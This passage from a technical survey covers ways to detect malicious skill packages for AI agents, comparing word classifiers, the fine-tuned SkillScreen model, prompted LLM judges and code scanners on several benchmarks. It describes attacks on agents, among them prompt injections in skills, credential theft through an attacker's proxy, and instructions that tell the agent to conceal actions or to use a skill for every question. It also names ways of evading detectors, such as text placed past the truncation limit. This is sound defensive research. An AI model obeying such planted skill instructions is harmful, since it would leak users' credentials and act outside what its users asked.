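| Words, logistic regression | 0.882 | 0.860 | 0.661 | 94.4% | 62.0% |
| Words, SVM | 0.932 | 0.916 | 0.665 | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| Characters, SVM | 0.921 | 0.883 | 0.653 | 95.7% | 64.4% |

On the random split, the word SVM missed 53 of 1,501 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 42 of 447 harmless ones. A rule that flagged every skill would have a macro-F1 of 0.435.

Logistic regression caught 91.6% of malicious skills on the random split and passed 89.5% of harmless ones. The average of the two rates was 90.5%, compared with 72.6% in the ClawHub experiment. Better labels and the benchmark's exclusion of uncertain cases probably both contribute to the difference.

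Exact words seem to carry much of the information. Wang and colleagues also used a small language model to represent each document's general meaning as 384 numbers, and trained logistic regression on those. The resulting classifier had a macro-F1 of only 0.636 on the random split. They did not adapt the language model to the task, so this is not a fair test of language models in general.

Word counting also needs few examples. When *SkillScreen* retrained the word SVM on a tenth of the training data, 681 skills, its average precision on unseen families was about 0.975, compared with 0.993 for all 6,814. (Average precision summarises precision at every level of recall, and a random ranking would score about 0.77 on this test set.)

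The method does much worse when a registry must catch nearly all risky skills. *SkillScreen* found that, to reach 99% recall, the word SVM had to flag 28.1% of harmless skills on a random split, 45.6% on unseen families and 82.2% on unseen sources. These figures use thresholds chosen on the test data. With a threshold chosen on validation data, the SVM flagged 60.6% of harmless skills on unseen families and 92.3% on unseen sources.

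### Why the classifiers flag unfamiliar harmless skills

On the unseen-source split, the word SVM missed only 37 of 839 malicious skills but flagged 340 of 545 harmless ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the classifiers fail mainly by labelling unfamiliar harmless skills as malicious.

A likely explanation is the composition of the training data. Nearly all the harmless training skills in this split come from SkillTrustBench, while the malicious ones come from eight collections. If the word "checklist" occurs in 40 malicious training skills from several collections but in no harmless ones, because the harmless skills in SkillTrustBench happen not to use it, the classifier gives the word a positive weight. A harmless skill from a new collection may contain dozens of such words, and the classifier then flags it because their weights add up, even though none of the words is related to an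 attack.

The results by collection fit this account. The SVM wrongly flagged 64.4% of the 455 harmless skills from the ATR collection and 52.2% of the 90 from SkillFortifyBench. On the random split, where training included other skills from both collections, it flagged 11 of 97 ATR skills (11.3%) and none of 14 from SkillFortifyBench. The two sets of test skills were not the same, but the difference is very large.

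Another possibility is that the ATR skills were flagged because they describe security tools and so use the vocabulary of attacks. *SkillScreen* checked this for its own small language model, which also flagged many ATR skills. Words such as "credential" and "payload" were no more common in the ATR skills the model flagged than in those it passed. Nobody has reported the same check for the word SVM, which depends more directly on individual words, so security vocabulary may still explain some of its flags.

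Text left over from generating the skills does not explain the SVM's high false-positive rate on unseen sources. The rate was still 62.4% after Wang and colleagues removed the leftover text they had identified.

The high recall is also less impressive than it looks. Most of the malicious test skills come from SkillHarm, which has no harmless ones. The SVM flagged 95.2% of the SkillHarm skills, but it may have recognised the attacks or merely reacted to an unfamiliar style. Collections that contain both kinds of skill are more informative, and Wang and colleagues held out four of these one at a time:

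| Collection held out | Malicious / harmless skills | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap | 86 / 45 | 67.4% | 93.3% |
| SkillTrustBench | 2,783 / 1,643 | 85.0% | 76.2% |
| ATR | 21 / 455 | 95.2% | 63.3% |
| SkillFortifyBench | 90 / 90 | 100% | 50.0% |

The SVM did worse than chance on AgentTrap, where it flagged harmless skills more often than malicious ones. It did better on SkillFortifyBench, where it flagged every malicious skill and half of the harmless ones. High recall on new sources is therefore not guaranteed. The SkillTrustBench result is an extreme case because holding out that collection removes most of the harmless training data.

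### What class balancing recovers

Malicious skills outnumber harmless ones by almost four to one in the unseen-source training data, which might make a classifier flag too many harmless skills. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing malicious skills from each part of the split until the two classes were the same size. The word SVM's false-positive rate on unseen sources fell from 62.4% to 43.3%, and its macro-F1 rose from 0.665 to 0.710.

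Balancing also lowered the SVM's recall from 95.6% to about 87%, as implied by its macro-F1 of 0.710 and false-positive rate of 43.3% on a test set with 545 skills of each kind. The balanced SVM wrongly flags about 19 fewer of every 100 harmless skills but misses about nine more of every 100 malicious ones. Raising the original classifier's threshold would also reduce both false alarms and recall. The comparison doesn't include an AUROC for the balanced version, so it is unclear whether balancing made the SVM better at telling the classes apart or mostly made it flag fewer skills.

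Another reason the macro-F1 scores are hard to compare is that balancing also changed the test set. With its original recall and false-positive rate, the SVM would score only about 0.635 on equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills. Compared with that score, balancing improved it by 0.075, not 0.045. The same adjustment shows no change for logistic regression. Its published score fell from 0.661 to 0.633, but the original classifier would also have scored 0.633 on the balanced test set.

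The class ratio was probably not the real problem, because the original classifiers already compensated for it by giving an error on a harmless training skill about four times the weight of an error on a malicious one. Balancing the classes removed three-quarters of the malicious training skills, and with them many words that had occurred only in malicious documents. That may be why it helped the SVM. But it added no new kinds of harmless skill, and the SVM still flagged more than two in five harmless skills.

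### Adding harmless examples from the registry

More varied harmless examples would address the problem more directly, and Sejfia and Schäfer's npm study gives some idea of how much they can help. Its harmless training data was also narrow, since all 1,147 examples were versions of packages that had malicious versions too. Sejfia and Schäfer then ran their system on everything published on npm in one week in 2021, retraining it each day on the previous days' uploads.

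On the first day, the decision tree wrongly flagged 932 of 23,452 new versions, or about 4%. The researchers then added that day's uploads to the training data, and the tree wrongly flagged 22 of 13,849 (0.16%) on the second day and no more than 17 on any later day. Over the week, the system as a whole found 95 previously unknown malicious versions among 96,287.

The fall is probably somewhat exaggerated. The system flagged so many uploads on the first day that the researchers examined only some of them and counted the rest as false alarms. They also treated every unflagged upload as harmless when retraining, so any malware the system had missed became an example of a harmless package. A skill registry that did this could teach its classifier to keep missing the same attack. Adding only reviewed skills to the training data would be safer but slower.

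Training a classifier on the kind of packages it will scan would not make most of its flags correct, because malicious uploads are rare. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages* (2023) describes a ten-day trial on new uploads to npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, that led to the removal of 58 malicious packages, 20 of them from PyPI. On PyPI, 3.1% of the flags from a classifier trained only on Python packages were correct, compared with 4.4% for one trained on both Python and JavaScript packages.

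## Fine-tuned language models and prompted judges

Unlike a word counter, a language model takes word order and context into account. Researchers classify skills with language models in two main ways. They fine-tune a small model, which means continuing its training on labelled skills, or they describe the task to a large general model and ask it to judge each skill. On shared tests, the fine-tuned models catch more malicious skills, while the best prompted judges raise far fewer false alarms on unfamiliar harmless skills.

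### How SkillScreen scores a skill

In *SkillScreen* (October 2026), Huang, Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model. Their classifier, also called SkillScreen, reads a skill's SKILL.md and gives it a score between 0 and 1.

The researchers framed the task as natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. The text is SKILL.md, and the statement is always "This AI agent skill is malicious." They started from OpenJev-2B, a version of the open model Qwen3.5-2B already trained in this kind of inference.

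For each skill, the model produces three raw scores, called logits: *s* for support, *c* for contradiction and *n* for neither. The final score is the share that goes to support:

score = e^*s* / (e^*s* + e^*c* + e^*n*)

If *s* is 3, *c* is 1 and *n* is −2, for example, the score is 20.09 / (20.09 + 2.72 + 0.14), or about 0.88.

During training, the right answer is "support" for a malicious skill and "contradiction" for a harmless one. The penalty for each skill is the negative logarithm of the share the model gave to the right answer, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. In the example, the penalty would be 0.13 if the skill were malicious and 2.13 if it were harmless.

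Adjusting all 2 billion parameters would take a lot of memory. The researchers instead used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and learns a small correction to some of them. These parameters are arranged in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix *W* with:

*W* + (α / *r*) × *B* × *A*

*B* has only *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows, so together they contain far fewer numbers than *W*. If *W* had 2,000 rows and columns and *r* were 8, *W* would hold 4 million numbers, while *B* and *A* would hold 16,000 each. SkillScreen uses *r* = 8 and α = 16. Including the final layer that produces the logits, training changes 2.19 million numbers, about 0.1% of the model. One pass through 6,814 labelled skills took under four hours on a 10 GB slice of a graphics processor.

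SkillScreen's default threshold is 0.5. To catch more attacks, the researchers also chose the highest threshold that still flagged 99% of malicious skills in the validation set, and fixed it before scoring any test skills. On the unseen-family split, this threshold was between 0.008 and 0.018, depending on the training run, so SkillScreen flagged even some skills to which it gave less than a 2% probability of being malicious.

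The model reads at most 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) and cuts off the end of anything longer. This affected only 17 of the 1,947 skills in the unseen-family test, but an attacker could exploit it by placing a harmful instruction after a long stretch of ordinary documentation. A registry would need to check files over this limit in sections or send them to a reviewer.

### Results on unseen attack families

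Huang and colleagues compared SkillScreen with three other kinds of detector on *MaliciousSkillBench*. The first was ModernBERT-large, an encoder, which is a language model that represents text as numbers but does not generate text. The researchers trained all 396 million of its parameters on the same skills. The others were the word SVM and several prompted judges, the best of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table shows results on the unseen-family split. Figures for SkillScreen and ModernBERT are averages over five training runs with different random seeds.

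| Detector | Recall at default threshold | False-positive rate at default threshold | False-positive rate at 99% recall | 95% interval for the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScreen | 95.6% | 3.3% | 22.6% | 13.5–37.0% |
| ModernBERT-large | 96.0% | 4.1% | 30.4% | 21.2–51.4% |
| Word SVM | 94.6% | 8.9% | 45.6% | 30.0–66.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.1% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.4–100% |
| GPT-5.5 with eight examples | 87.9% | 2.5% | 95.7% | 93.7–97.5% |
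| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 71.1% | 1.3% | 86.8% | 83.7–100% |

SkillScreen and ModernBERT perform about equally well near the default threshold. When both catch 95.6% of malicious skills, they flag the same share of harmless ones. The 95% interval for the difference in that share is −1.8 to +2.0 percentage points.

At 99% recall, SkillScreen flags 7.8 percentage points fewer harmless skills than ModernBERT, but the interval runs from 3.4 points more to 22.1 points fewer, so this test does not show which model is better. All five SkillScreen runs did better than all five ModernBERT runs, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because every run used the same test skills. A detector can miss only 15 of the 1,500 malicious skills at 99% recall, so a few unusual ones determine the threshold. SkillScreen's 23-point lead over the word SVM is more certain, with an interval of 6.8 to 39.8 points.

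Some of this recall may come from recognising collections that contributed only malicious skills to the benchmark. Two of these, MalSkillBench and SkillHarm, supply about 71% of the malicious test skills. SkillScreen missed 3% of those from MalSkillBench and none from SkillHarm, but it missed 45% of the 22 malicious skills from AgentTrap, a collection with both malicious and benign skills. If every collection with at least five malicious test skills counts equally, SkillScreen's recall falls to 79%, compared with 84% for ModernBERT and 77% for the word SVM.

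Exact wording seems to matter less. When a language model paraphrased every sentence in 200 malicious skills but left the commands unchanged, average recall fell only from 96.6% to 96.0%. Recall does fall when the evidence of an attack is not in SKILL.md.

### How much the labels and the statement contribute

Fine-tuning accounts for most of SkillScreen's performance. Before fine-tuning, OpenJev-2B caught 4.2% of malicious skills at the default threshold. The earlier inference training made no clear difference when all the labels were available. A model trained from plain Qwen3.5-2B flagged 21.1% of harmless skills at 99% recall, slightly fewer than SkillScreen did.

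The choice of statement has a less certain effect. Replacing the statement with an unrelated sentence raised the false-positive rate at 99% recall to 28.9%, though the interval for the difference includes zero. Leaving it blank raised the rate to 44.7%. That result comes from a single training run, but the interval for the difference excludes zero.

SkillScreen's starting model and statement both reduced false alarms when it was trained on fewer labels. After training on a quarter of the data (1,704 skills), it flagged 7.8% of harmless skills at the default threshold, compared with 19.2% for the version that started from plain Qwen3.5-2B and 16.1% for the version with an unrelated statement. All three had similar recall.

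When trained on only 681 skills, SkillScreen ranked skills less accurately than the word SVM. At thresholds set for 99% recall on the validation data, it flagged between 89% and 96% of harmless test skills. A registry with a few hundred labelled skills would probably do better to start with word counting.

### Results on unseen sources

On the unseen-source split, every trained detector produced many more false alarms.

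| Detector | Recall at default threshold | False-positive rate at default threshold | AUROC | False-positive rate at 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScreen | 97.3% | 36.0% | 0.916 | 50.5% |
| ModernBERT-large | 94.1% | 54.8% | 0.769 | 74.7% |
| Word SVM | 95.6% | 62.4% | 0.809 | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.8% | 0.9% | 0.914 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 with eight examples | 60.4% | 2.2% | 0.941 | 79.8% |

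SkillScreen clearly leads ModernBERT here at 99% recall, by 24.1 points (interval 14.4 to 32.7). The comparison excludes one ModernBERT run whose training failed, and including it would widen the lead. However, both models made only one pass through the training data, and ModernBERT might have improved with more.

Even the best trained detector flags half of the harmless skills at this recall, and this problem does not show up on the validation set. The thresholds that Huang and colleagues chose flagged 8% to 11% of harmless validation skills but 56% to 64% of harmless test skills. Of the 169 harmless validation skills, 165 came from SkillTrustBench, which also dominates the harmless training data. A registry that tuned its threshold on skills like those in its training set could expect a similar rise in false positives when a new group of authors started uploading.

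### Why prompted judges do badly at 99% recall

The prompt for the judges in this comparison described malicious behaviour, such as credential theft and hidden payloads, and stated that installation, security testing and documented network access can be legitimate. Each judge returned a yes-or-no verdict and a probability that the skill was malicious, and the researchers used the probability.

GPT-5.5 rarely flagged a harmless skill but missed more than a quarter of the malicious ones in the unseen-family test. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini had lower recall, at 66% and 56%. Grok 4.3 caught 68% of malicious skills but flagged 28% of harmless ones, and its verdict contradicted the probability it gave for 242 of the 1,947 skills.

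Adding eight labelled examples to the prompt helped GPT-5.5 considerably. Much of the gain came from SkillHarm, where its miss rate fell from 83% to 3%. The examples may have shown the model how the benchmark defines "malicious", since a few short examples seem unlikely to have made it that much better at finding attacks. If so, some of its original misses occurred because it was using a different definition.

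The results at 99% recall are also poor because judges tend to reuse a few round numbers. In these tests, each judge gave only 13 to 60 distinct probabilities. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.9 to 90 of 100 malicious skills and 0.02 to the other ten. It also gives 0.02 to 900 of 1,000 harmless skills and 0.01 to the rest. Any threshold above 0.02 catches at most 90% of the malicious skills. A threshold of 0.02 catches all of them but also flags 900 harmless skills, and no threshold gives a result in between.

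Prompted models also give coarse confidence scores on other tasks. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) tested nine models on three sets of yes-or-no language questions. The models' stated probabilities generally ranked the answers well but had a median of only six distinct values. Asking for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six cases tested.

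Using the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible word or digit works better than asking it to state its confidence. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), stated confidence took at most 12 distinct values, while a version that used the digit probabilities took at least 630. Many commercial services do not provide these probabilities. Asking the same question in several ways also gives finer scores, but classifying each skill then costs several times as much.

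Huang and colleagues acknowledge that either method would give the judges finer scores at 99% recall. Their figures of 87% or more therefore apply to judges asked once for a number, and are weaker evidence of how language models could perform with a better scoring method.

Finer scores would help only if they separated the missed attacks from harmless skills. When Sun and colleagues combined the answers to ten sub-questions, the median number of score levels rose from six to 228, but the ranking improved in only 4 of 25 cases. On unseen families, SkillScreen would probably stay ahead of GPT-5.5 even with finer scores, because its AUROC is 0.992 and GPT-5.5's best is 0.958. On unseen sources, GPT-5.5 with eight examples already has the higher AUROC, and a finer score might let it overtake SkillScreen.

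Some systems divide the judge's task into narrower questions to make the verdict more accurate. *SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026) first filters skills with fixed rules, then gives a language model four separate security questions. In the final stage, three models form a jury and debate any disagreement. The system reached 94.5% recall and 91.2% precision on 390 labelled skills, at an average cost of $0.006 per skill. On 52 packages for the office software Feishu, the rules raised 14 flags, and the language-model stage dismissed 13 as false alarms.

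### Skills that differ in one command

Prompted judges do much better on some harmless skills that look like attacks, such as those from SkillFortifyBench, which differ from their malicious counterparts only in their commands. When SkillScreen was trained without this collection, every run flagged all 90 harmless skills and all 90 malicious ones, whereas GPT-5.5 flagged none of the harmless ones.

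SkillScreen had probably learned to associate short, unfamiliar, formulaic documents with attacks. GPT-5.5 seems to have recognised what the commands do, but the test does not establish that it relied on the commands alone, because at least one of the harmless skills also states that it writes nothing and does not use the network. An attacker could make the same claim in a malicious skill.

GPT-5.5 also flagged only 1.1% of the 455 harmless security-related skills from the ATR collection, compared with 17% to 30% for SkillScreen and 46% for ModernBERT. Huang and colleagues tried keeping only the SkillScreen flags that GPT-5.5 confirmed, using the thresholds for 99% validation recall. The false-positive rate fell below 1% on both splits, but GPT-5.5 also rejected many correct flags, so recall fell to 71.8% on unseen families and 42.7% on unseen sources.

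Cost matters less than these errors for a registry of ClawHub's size. SkillScreen scores 1,000 skills in about four and a half minutes on a slice of a graphics processor. The GPT-5.5 and Grok judges cost $4.30 to $8.80 per 1,000 skills, and the smaller judges cost $0.80 to $1.20. Checking all 67,453 skills in ClawHub's May snapshot once would cost roughly $290 to $590 with GPT-5.5 and would take SkillScreen about five hours.

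### Showing the judge only a few passages

A judge that reads a whole skill may overlook one harmful line in several pages of ordinary documentation. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a system called Locate-and-Judge that is meant to avoid this. A small model selects five passages, and a larger one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judges each passage with a little surrounding text. The system flags the skill if any passage scores above a threshold.

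The selection uses attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. The prompt for the small model, which has half a billion parameters, contains the skill and a request to understand its operational instructions. The system measures how much attention each token in the skill receives from the tokens that follow the skill in the prompt, averaged over the model's last four layers. A passage's score is the sum of these averages for all its tokens.

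The scoring method is based on the plausible idea that an injected instruction has to attract the model's attention to work. However, it also favours long passages, because each additional token can only raise the sum.

The laboratory test had only 21 malicious skills, which were labeled as malicious because the researchers had inserted attacks into them. The five passages selected by attention included the attack in 86% of these skills, the same share as when passages were selected by counting suspicious keywords. With ten passages, attention reached 95%, while the keyword count remained at 86%. The complete system, in which the judge scored only the five selected passages, caught 11 of the 21 skills without a false alarm. The judge caught ten when it scored every passage, so limiting it to five did not reduce recall, but the system still missed nearly half of the attacks.

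Etteib and colleagues then scanned 134,934 skills from the marketplaces LobeHub, ClawHub and Skills.sh. They set a high threshold so that reviewers would not waste time on false alarms. Two of the authors labelled 359 flagged skills independently, reading each skill in full:

| Reviewers' verdict | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious | 131 |
| Offensive or dual-use tool | 80 |
| False alarm | 27 |
| Still disputed | 121 |

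The reported precision of 83% (131 of 158) excludes dual-use tools and the third of flagged skills that reviewers could not agree on. Across all flagged skills, the malicious share would be 36% if none of the disputed skills were malicious and 70% if all of them were.

Some of the confirmed skills would be hard to recognise from keywords. One appears to be a stock-analysis tool but sends its requests through a proxy server that the attacker controls. The proxy's address and login details are in a single line of the skill's text. The attacker can read the user's queries and alter the answers without running any command on the user's machine.

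Of the 131 malicious skills, Locate-and-Judge found 109, and a comparison method in which the same judge read every skill in full found 81. Only the full reading found the other 22. The difference was largest for the 82 skills that disguised their purpose, of which Locate-and-Judge found 68 and the full reading found 37.

This supports the idea that long documents distract the judge, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In a smaller comparison on 65 malicious skills from the same review, full reading caught 58 and Locate-and-Judge caught 62. Neither comparison includes attacks that both methods missed, and nobody reviewed a sample of the unflagged skills.

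The savings are also modest. Judging selected passages cost about $34 for the whole collection, compared with $76 for reading every skill in full.

### Using a model's internal states

A registry that runs its own language model can also train a classifier on the numbers the model computes as it processes text, without having it generate an answer. *LatentTriad* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with models of around 7 or 8 billion parameters. The model processes a user's task together with the whole skill package. The system then extracts the model's internal representations of the skill's stated purpose, the skill's instructions and files, and the complete input.

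Three small classifiers use these representations. The first assesses the complete input, the second assesses the operations, and the third assesses whether purpose, operations and context fit together as they do in harmless skills. The final score is:

score = max(context, min(operations, consistency))

If the three probabilities are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, the score is 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the skill passes. A high score for risky operations flags a skill only if the consistency score is also high. This resembles the relational view of risk, in which the same action can be legitimate in one skill and malicious in another.

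The test used 5,830 packages from five existing datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B, the system caught 99.2% of malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of harmless ones. When each dataset counted equally, F1 fell from 99.0% to 94.4%, so the result depends partly on the largest datasets. Because the training skills came from the same datasets, the figures are best compared with SkillScreen's results on familiar sources.

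The prompted judge in this test caught only 20.5% of malicious skills, but it used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, a much weaker baseline than GPT-5.5. The system is also harder to use at upload, because no user has given the agent a task yet. The registry would have to invent one, perhaps from the skill's description, which the skill's author controls.

### Converting a skill into a structured record

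A judge may also miss a risk because the relevant facts are scattered through a document. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Skill Text to Skill Structure*, address this by having a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, convert SKILL.md into a structured record before anyone assesses the risk. The record has three layers:

- The scheduling layer describes what the skill is for, what it needs and what it produces.
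- The structural layer divides the work into phases, such as preparing, acting and checking the result.
- The logical layer lists individual actions, using 12 fixed types of action and eight types of resource.

For example, an instruction to read a saved login token and send it to a server could become a READ action on CREDENTIALS followed by a TRANSFER action on the NETWORK. Under the conversion prompt, the model must include only what the document supports and not guess at hidden behaviour.

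The researchers used 252 skills to test whether these records help a judge. Three language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, labelled each skill for six kinds of risk: data exfiltration, destructive behaviour, privilege escalation, covert execution, resource abuse and credential access. The models voted again where they disagreed, and the majority decided each label. People checked only a sample. The labels reflect what a skill has the authority to do more than whether it is malicious. Nearly half of the skills have a data exfiltration label, which can apply to a legitimate tool that sends emails.

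DeepSeek-V3.2 then judged the same skills from different inputs. Macro-F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for the six risks.

| Input to the judge | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and description | 82.3% | 14.8% | 0.235 |
| Full SKILL.md | 82.8% | 28.3% | 0.409 |
| Structured record | 84.1% | 31.5% | 0.422 |
| Full SKILL.md and structured record | 88.4% | 38.2% | 0.509 |

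Adding the record to the document improved macro-F1 by 0.101 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.152), so chance in which skills were sampled is unlikely to explain the gain. For a Gmail skill, the judge detected just the exfiltration risk when given only SKILL.md. With the record, which listed the skill's scattered operations in one place, it also detected the risks of destructive behaviour and resource abuse.

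The labelling process may exaggerate the benefit, however, because the three models that produced the labels were also given the structured records. A judge with the same records therefore had an advantage in matching the labels. Liang and colleagues required each positive label to have support in the original document, but a record can still influence which passages a model picks out. Labels from people who had read only the skills would make a fairer test. Even with both inputs, the judge missed more than 60% of the labelled risks.

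The conversion also introduces errors. Human reviewers checked records for 100 skills and found that the original document supported 83% of the entries they examined. A poor record can mislead a judge that would have been right without it. For example, the skill electric-proxy-auth handles login tokens and other secrets. The judge correctly identified the credential and exfiltration risks from SKILL.md alone. When it also received the record, which emphasised checking inputs and constructing requests, it reported neither risk.

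## Scanners that read code and compare it with the description

The structured records in the previous section list what a skill's document tells the agent to do. Security scanners build similar lists from a skill's scripts. Code has a strict grammar, so an ordinary program can do much of this work without a language model. Scanners mainly search for suspicious patterns, follow sensitive data through the code, and compare what a skill declares with what it can do. Many then use a language model to interpret the findings.

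### Three checks on a harmless skill

Suppose a skill has the description "Gets a city's forecast from an online weather service and saves it to a file." Its script contains these lines:

```
key = os.environ["WEATHER_KEY"]
query = {"city": city, "key": key}
reply = requests.get(WEATHER_SERVICE, params=query)
print(reply.text)
```

The first line reads the user's key for the weather service from an environment variable. The second combines the key with the name of the city, and the third sends both to the service, which needs the key to identify the customer. The skill is harmless, but all three methods report a finding.

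A pattern rule searches for a fixed form of text. One rule might match `os.environ[`, which reads an environment variable, and another might match `requests.get(`, which contacts a server. Rules are fast, and a reviewer can see why one matched. But these two matches don't show whether the code sends the variable's value to the server. An attacker can also avoid a rule by writing the same operation differently.

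Taint analysis marks the value from a sensitive source, here the environment variable, as tainted, along with everything computed from it. It reports a finding if tainted data reaches a sink, such as an outgoing connection. Here the taint passes from `key` to `query` and then to the weather service. If the script read the key but sent only the city, the two pattern rules would still match, but taint analysis would report nothing. The analysis does not establish whether the recipient is entitled to the key.

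The third method compares the description with the code. The description says the skill accesses the network and saves a file. The code does access the network, but it never saves a file, and it also reads and sends a credential that the description doesn't mention. The skill's author could fix both mismatches by mentioning the credential and deleting the claim about the file. A thief could also mention the credential and invent a plausible reason for needing it.

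### How SkillsMetric combines the checks

*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) combines these methods in a scanner that reads SKILL.md and the scripts in five stages. Each stage produces a score, and the weighted scores add up to a total between 0 and 100.

| Stage | What it looks for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern density | Dangerous commands and code, relative to the length of the text | 0.15 |
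| Statistical anomaly | Unusual distributions of characters, as in encoded or encrypted data | 0.20 |
| Taint analysis | Sensitive data that the code reads, transforms and sends | 0.30 |
| Import anomaly | Combinations of code libraries that are rare in harmless skills | 0.15 |
| Capability mismatch | Behaviour in the code that SKILL.md does not declare | 0.10 |

The scanner flags skills that score at least 25 points. It adds 5 points if two independent stages find something and 10 if three or more do. A complete chain from source to sink gets the maximum taint score, which adds 30 points and is enough for a flag, while the maximum mismatch score adds only 10.

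Chen and colleagues gave mismatch the lowest weight because developers of harmless skills declare capabilities so inconsistently that a missing declaration is weak evidence of malice. They gave complete taint chains the highest weight because these are rare in harmless code. They chose the weights by hand after looking at how each stage scored their harmless and malicious skills, so the test results may somewhat overstate how well the scanner performs.

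The test used 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious ones that the researchers had made. The scanner caught 62.4% of the malicious skills, with an AUROC of 0.93. Precision was 63.4% in a single run and 89.4% in cross-validation, although recall was almost the same. That works out to about 96 false alarms in the single run and 20 in cross-validation, and the paper does not explain the difference.

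The results for each type of attack are more informative, though the numbers are small. The scanner caught 26 of 28 skills that sent data out but none of the 11 that destroyed files or permissions on the user's machine. The 11 it missed used ordinary commands that also appear in cleanup scripts, and they sent no data off the machine. The scanner caught 5 of 12 prompt injections, and those five contained blocks of code that the pattern rules could match.

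Chen and colleagues also scanned the SKILL.md files of 138,133 public skills and flagged 1.75%. They inspected the highest-scoring ones and found that most were legitimate security tools. This kind of scanner can identify skills that contain dangerous operations, but someone still has to decide whether the operations suit the task.

### Using a language model to check the rules

A language model can make some of these decisions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used one to check the findings of broad pattern rules. Several of these researchers later worked on the study that confirmed 157 malicious skills by running them.

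Their system first applies the rules to SKILL.md and the scripts. One rule flags code that sends data to a web address, and another flags commands that download a script and immediately run it. LLM Guard, a set of ready-made text classifiers, separately checks for prompt injection, exposed passwords and invisible characters. If either tool finds something, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the whole skill and classifies it as vulnerable or not. Its confidence must be at least 0.6 to confirm a finding and at least 0.8 to overturn one from the rules.

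The researchers tested the system on 200 skills that two security experts had labelled, 63 of them vulnerable.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules alone | 71.4% | 91.2% |
| Rules, LLM Guard and Claude | 86.7% | 82.5% |

The full system found 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills and raised eight false alarms, four of them on legitimate security tools. Claude removed many of the rules' false alarms but also dismissed some real problems. The system missed skills that built a web address from separate pieces, described a harmful action in innocent terms, or delayed the action until a certain condition was met.

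Liu and colleagues then applied the system to 31,132 skills collected from skills.rest and SkillsMP in December 2025. The first stage selected 12,847 skills, and the full system classified 8,126 of them, or 26.1% of the collection, as vulnerable. Repeated runs and changes to the prompt gave somewhat different verdicts, so they estimated the true share at between 23% and 30%.

"Vulnerable" here broadly covers malicious code, careless code and patterns that could be dangerous even in an honest skill. Both a package that steals passwords and one that does not specify exact versions of the software it depends on count as vulnerable.

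The researchers considered 5.2% of the skills likely to be malicious because they had a high-severity pattern, such as disguised code or the collection of secret keys. The true share is probably far lower. The later study of the same two marketplaces confirmed only 157 of 98,380 skills, or 0.16%, as malicious. It must have missed some, but the severity of a pattern is weak evidence of the skill author's intent. The system classed 67.4% of skills for security testing as vulnerable, presumably in many cases because security testing requires the behaviour it flags.

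### A shared vocabulary for descriptions and code

Comparing a skill's declarations with its behaviour could help separate such tools from disguised attacks. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) cites two earlier attempts to do this for mobile apps. WHYPER (2013) looked for sentences in an Android app's description that explained why the app needed a permission. *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (2014) grouped apps by the topics in their descriptions and compared the system functions used within each group. A weather app would stand out from its group for sending text messages, but not for checking the user's location.

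Android has a fixed list of permissions and system functions to compare with the description. Skills have no such list, and their instructions can cause actions as well as describe them. Wu and colleagues, who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, therefore defined 29 capabilities that can apply to a skill's description, instructions or code:

| Category | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
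| Network | 4 | Send a web request, download and run a program |
| Files | 7 | Read project files, read sensitive files, delete |
| Running programs | 4 | Run a shell command, run text as code |
| Environment | 3 | Read one environment variable, read all of them |
| Encoding | 3 | Encode, encrypt or compress data |
| Credentials | 3 | Read, create or send a credential |
| Instructions to the agent | 5 | Override other instructions, conceal an action |

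Their system, called BIV, builds two sets for each skill. *D* contains the declared capabilities and *A* the actual ones. It then calculates two differences:

undeclared capabilities = *A* − *D*

unused declarations = *D* − *A*

For the weather skill, *D* would contain sending a web request and writing a file. *A* would contain sending a web request, reading an environment variable, reading a credential and sending a credential. The last three are undeclared capabilities, and writing a file is an unused declaration.

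To find *D*, a program reads the formal fields in the skill's header and configuration files, and Claude Opus 4.6 reads the description. To find *A*, other programs analyse the scripts, and Claude reads the instructions. BIV sorts text by what it does, not by where it appears, so an order to the agent counts as an instruction even in the header. For example, the metadata of one real skill, presented as a messaging tool, contained an instruction for the agent to use the skill for every question.

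Language models can report capabilities that a skill doesn't have, so Claude has to quote a passage from the skill for each capability it reports. A program rejects any claim whose quotation does not appear in the skill, and it rejected 5.7% of claims.

BIV analyses Python more thoroughly than JavaScript and shell scripts. It performs taint analysis across functions in Python, but in the other two it searches for text patterns and connects a source to a sink only if both are in the same file. It would therefore miss a JavaScript skill that reads a password in one file and sends it from another.

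### Most mismatches are probably innocent

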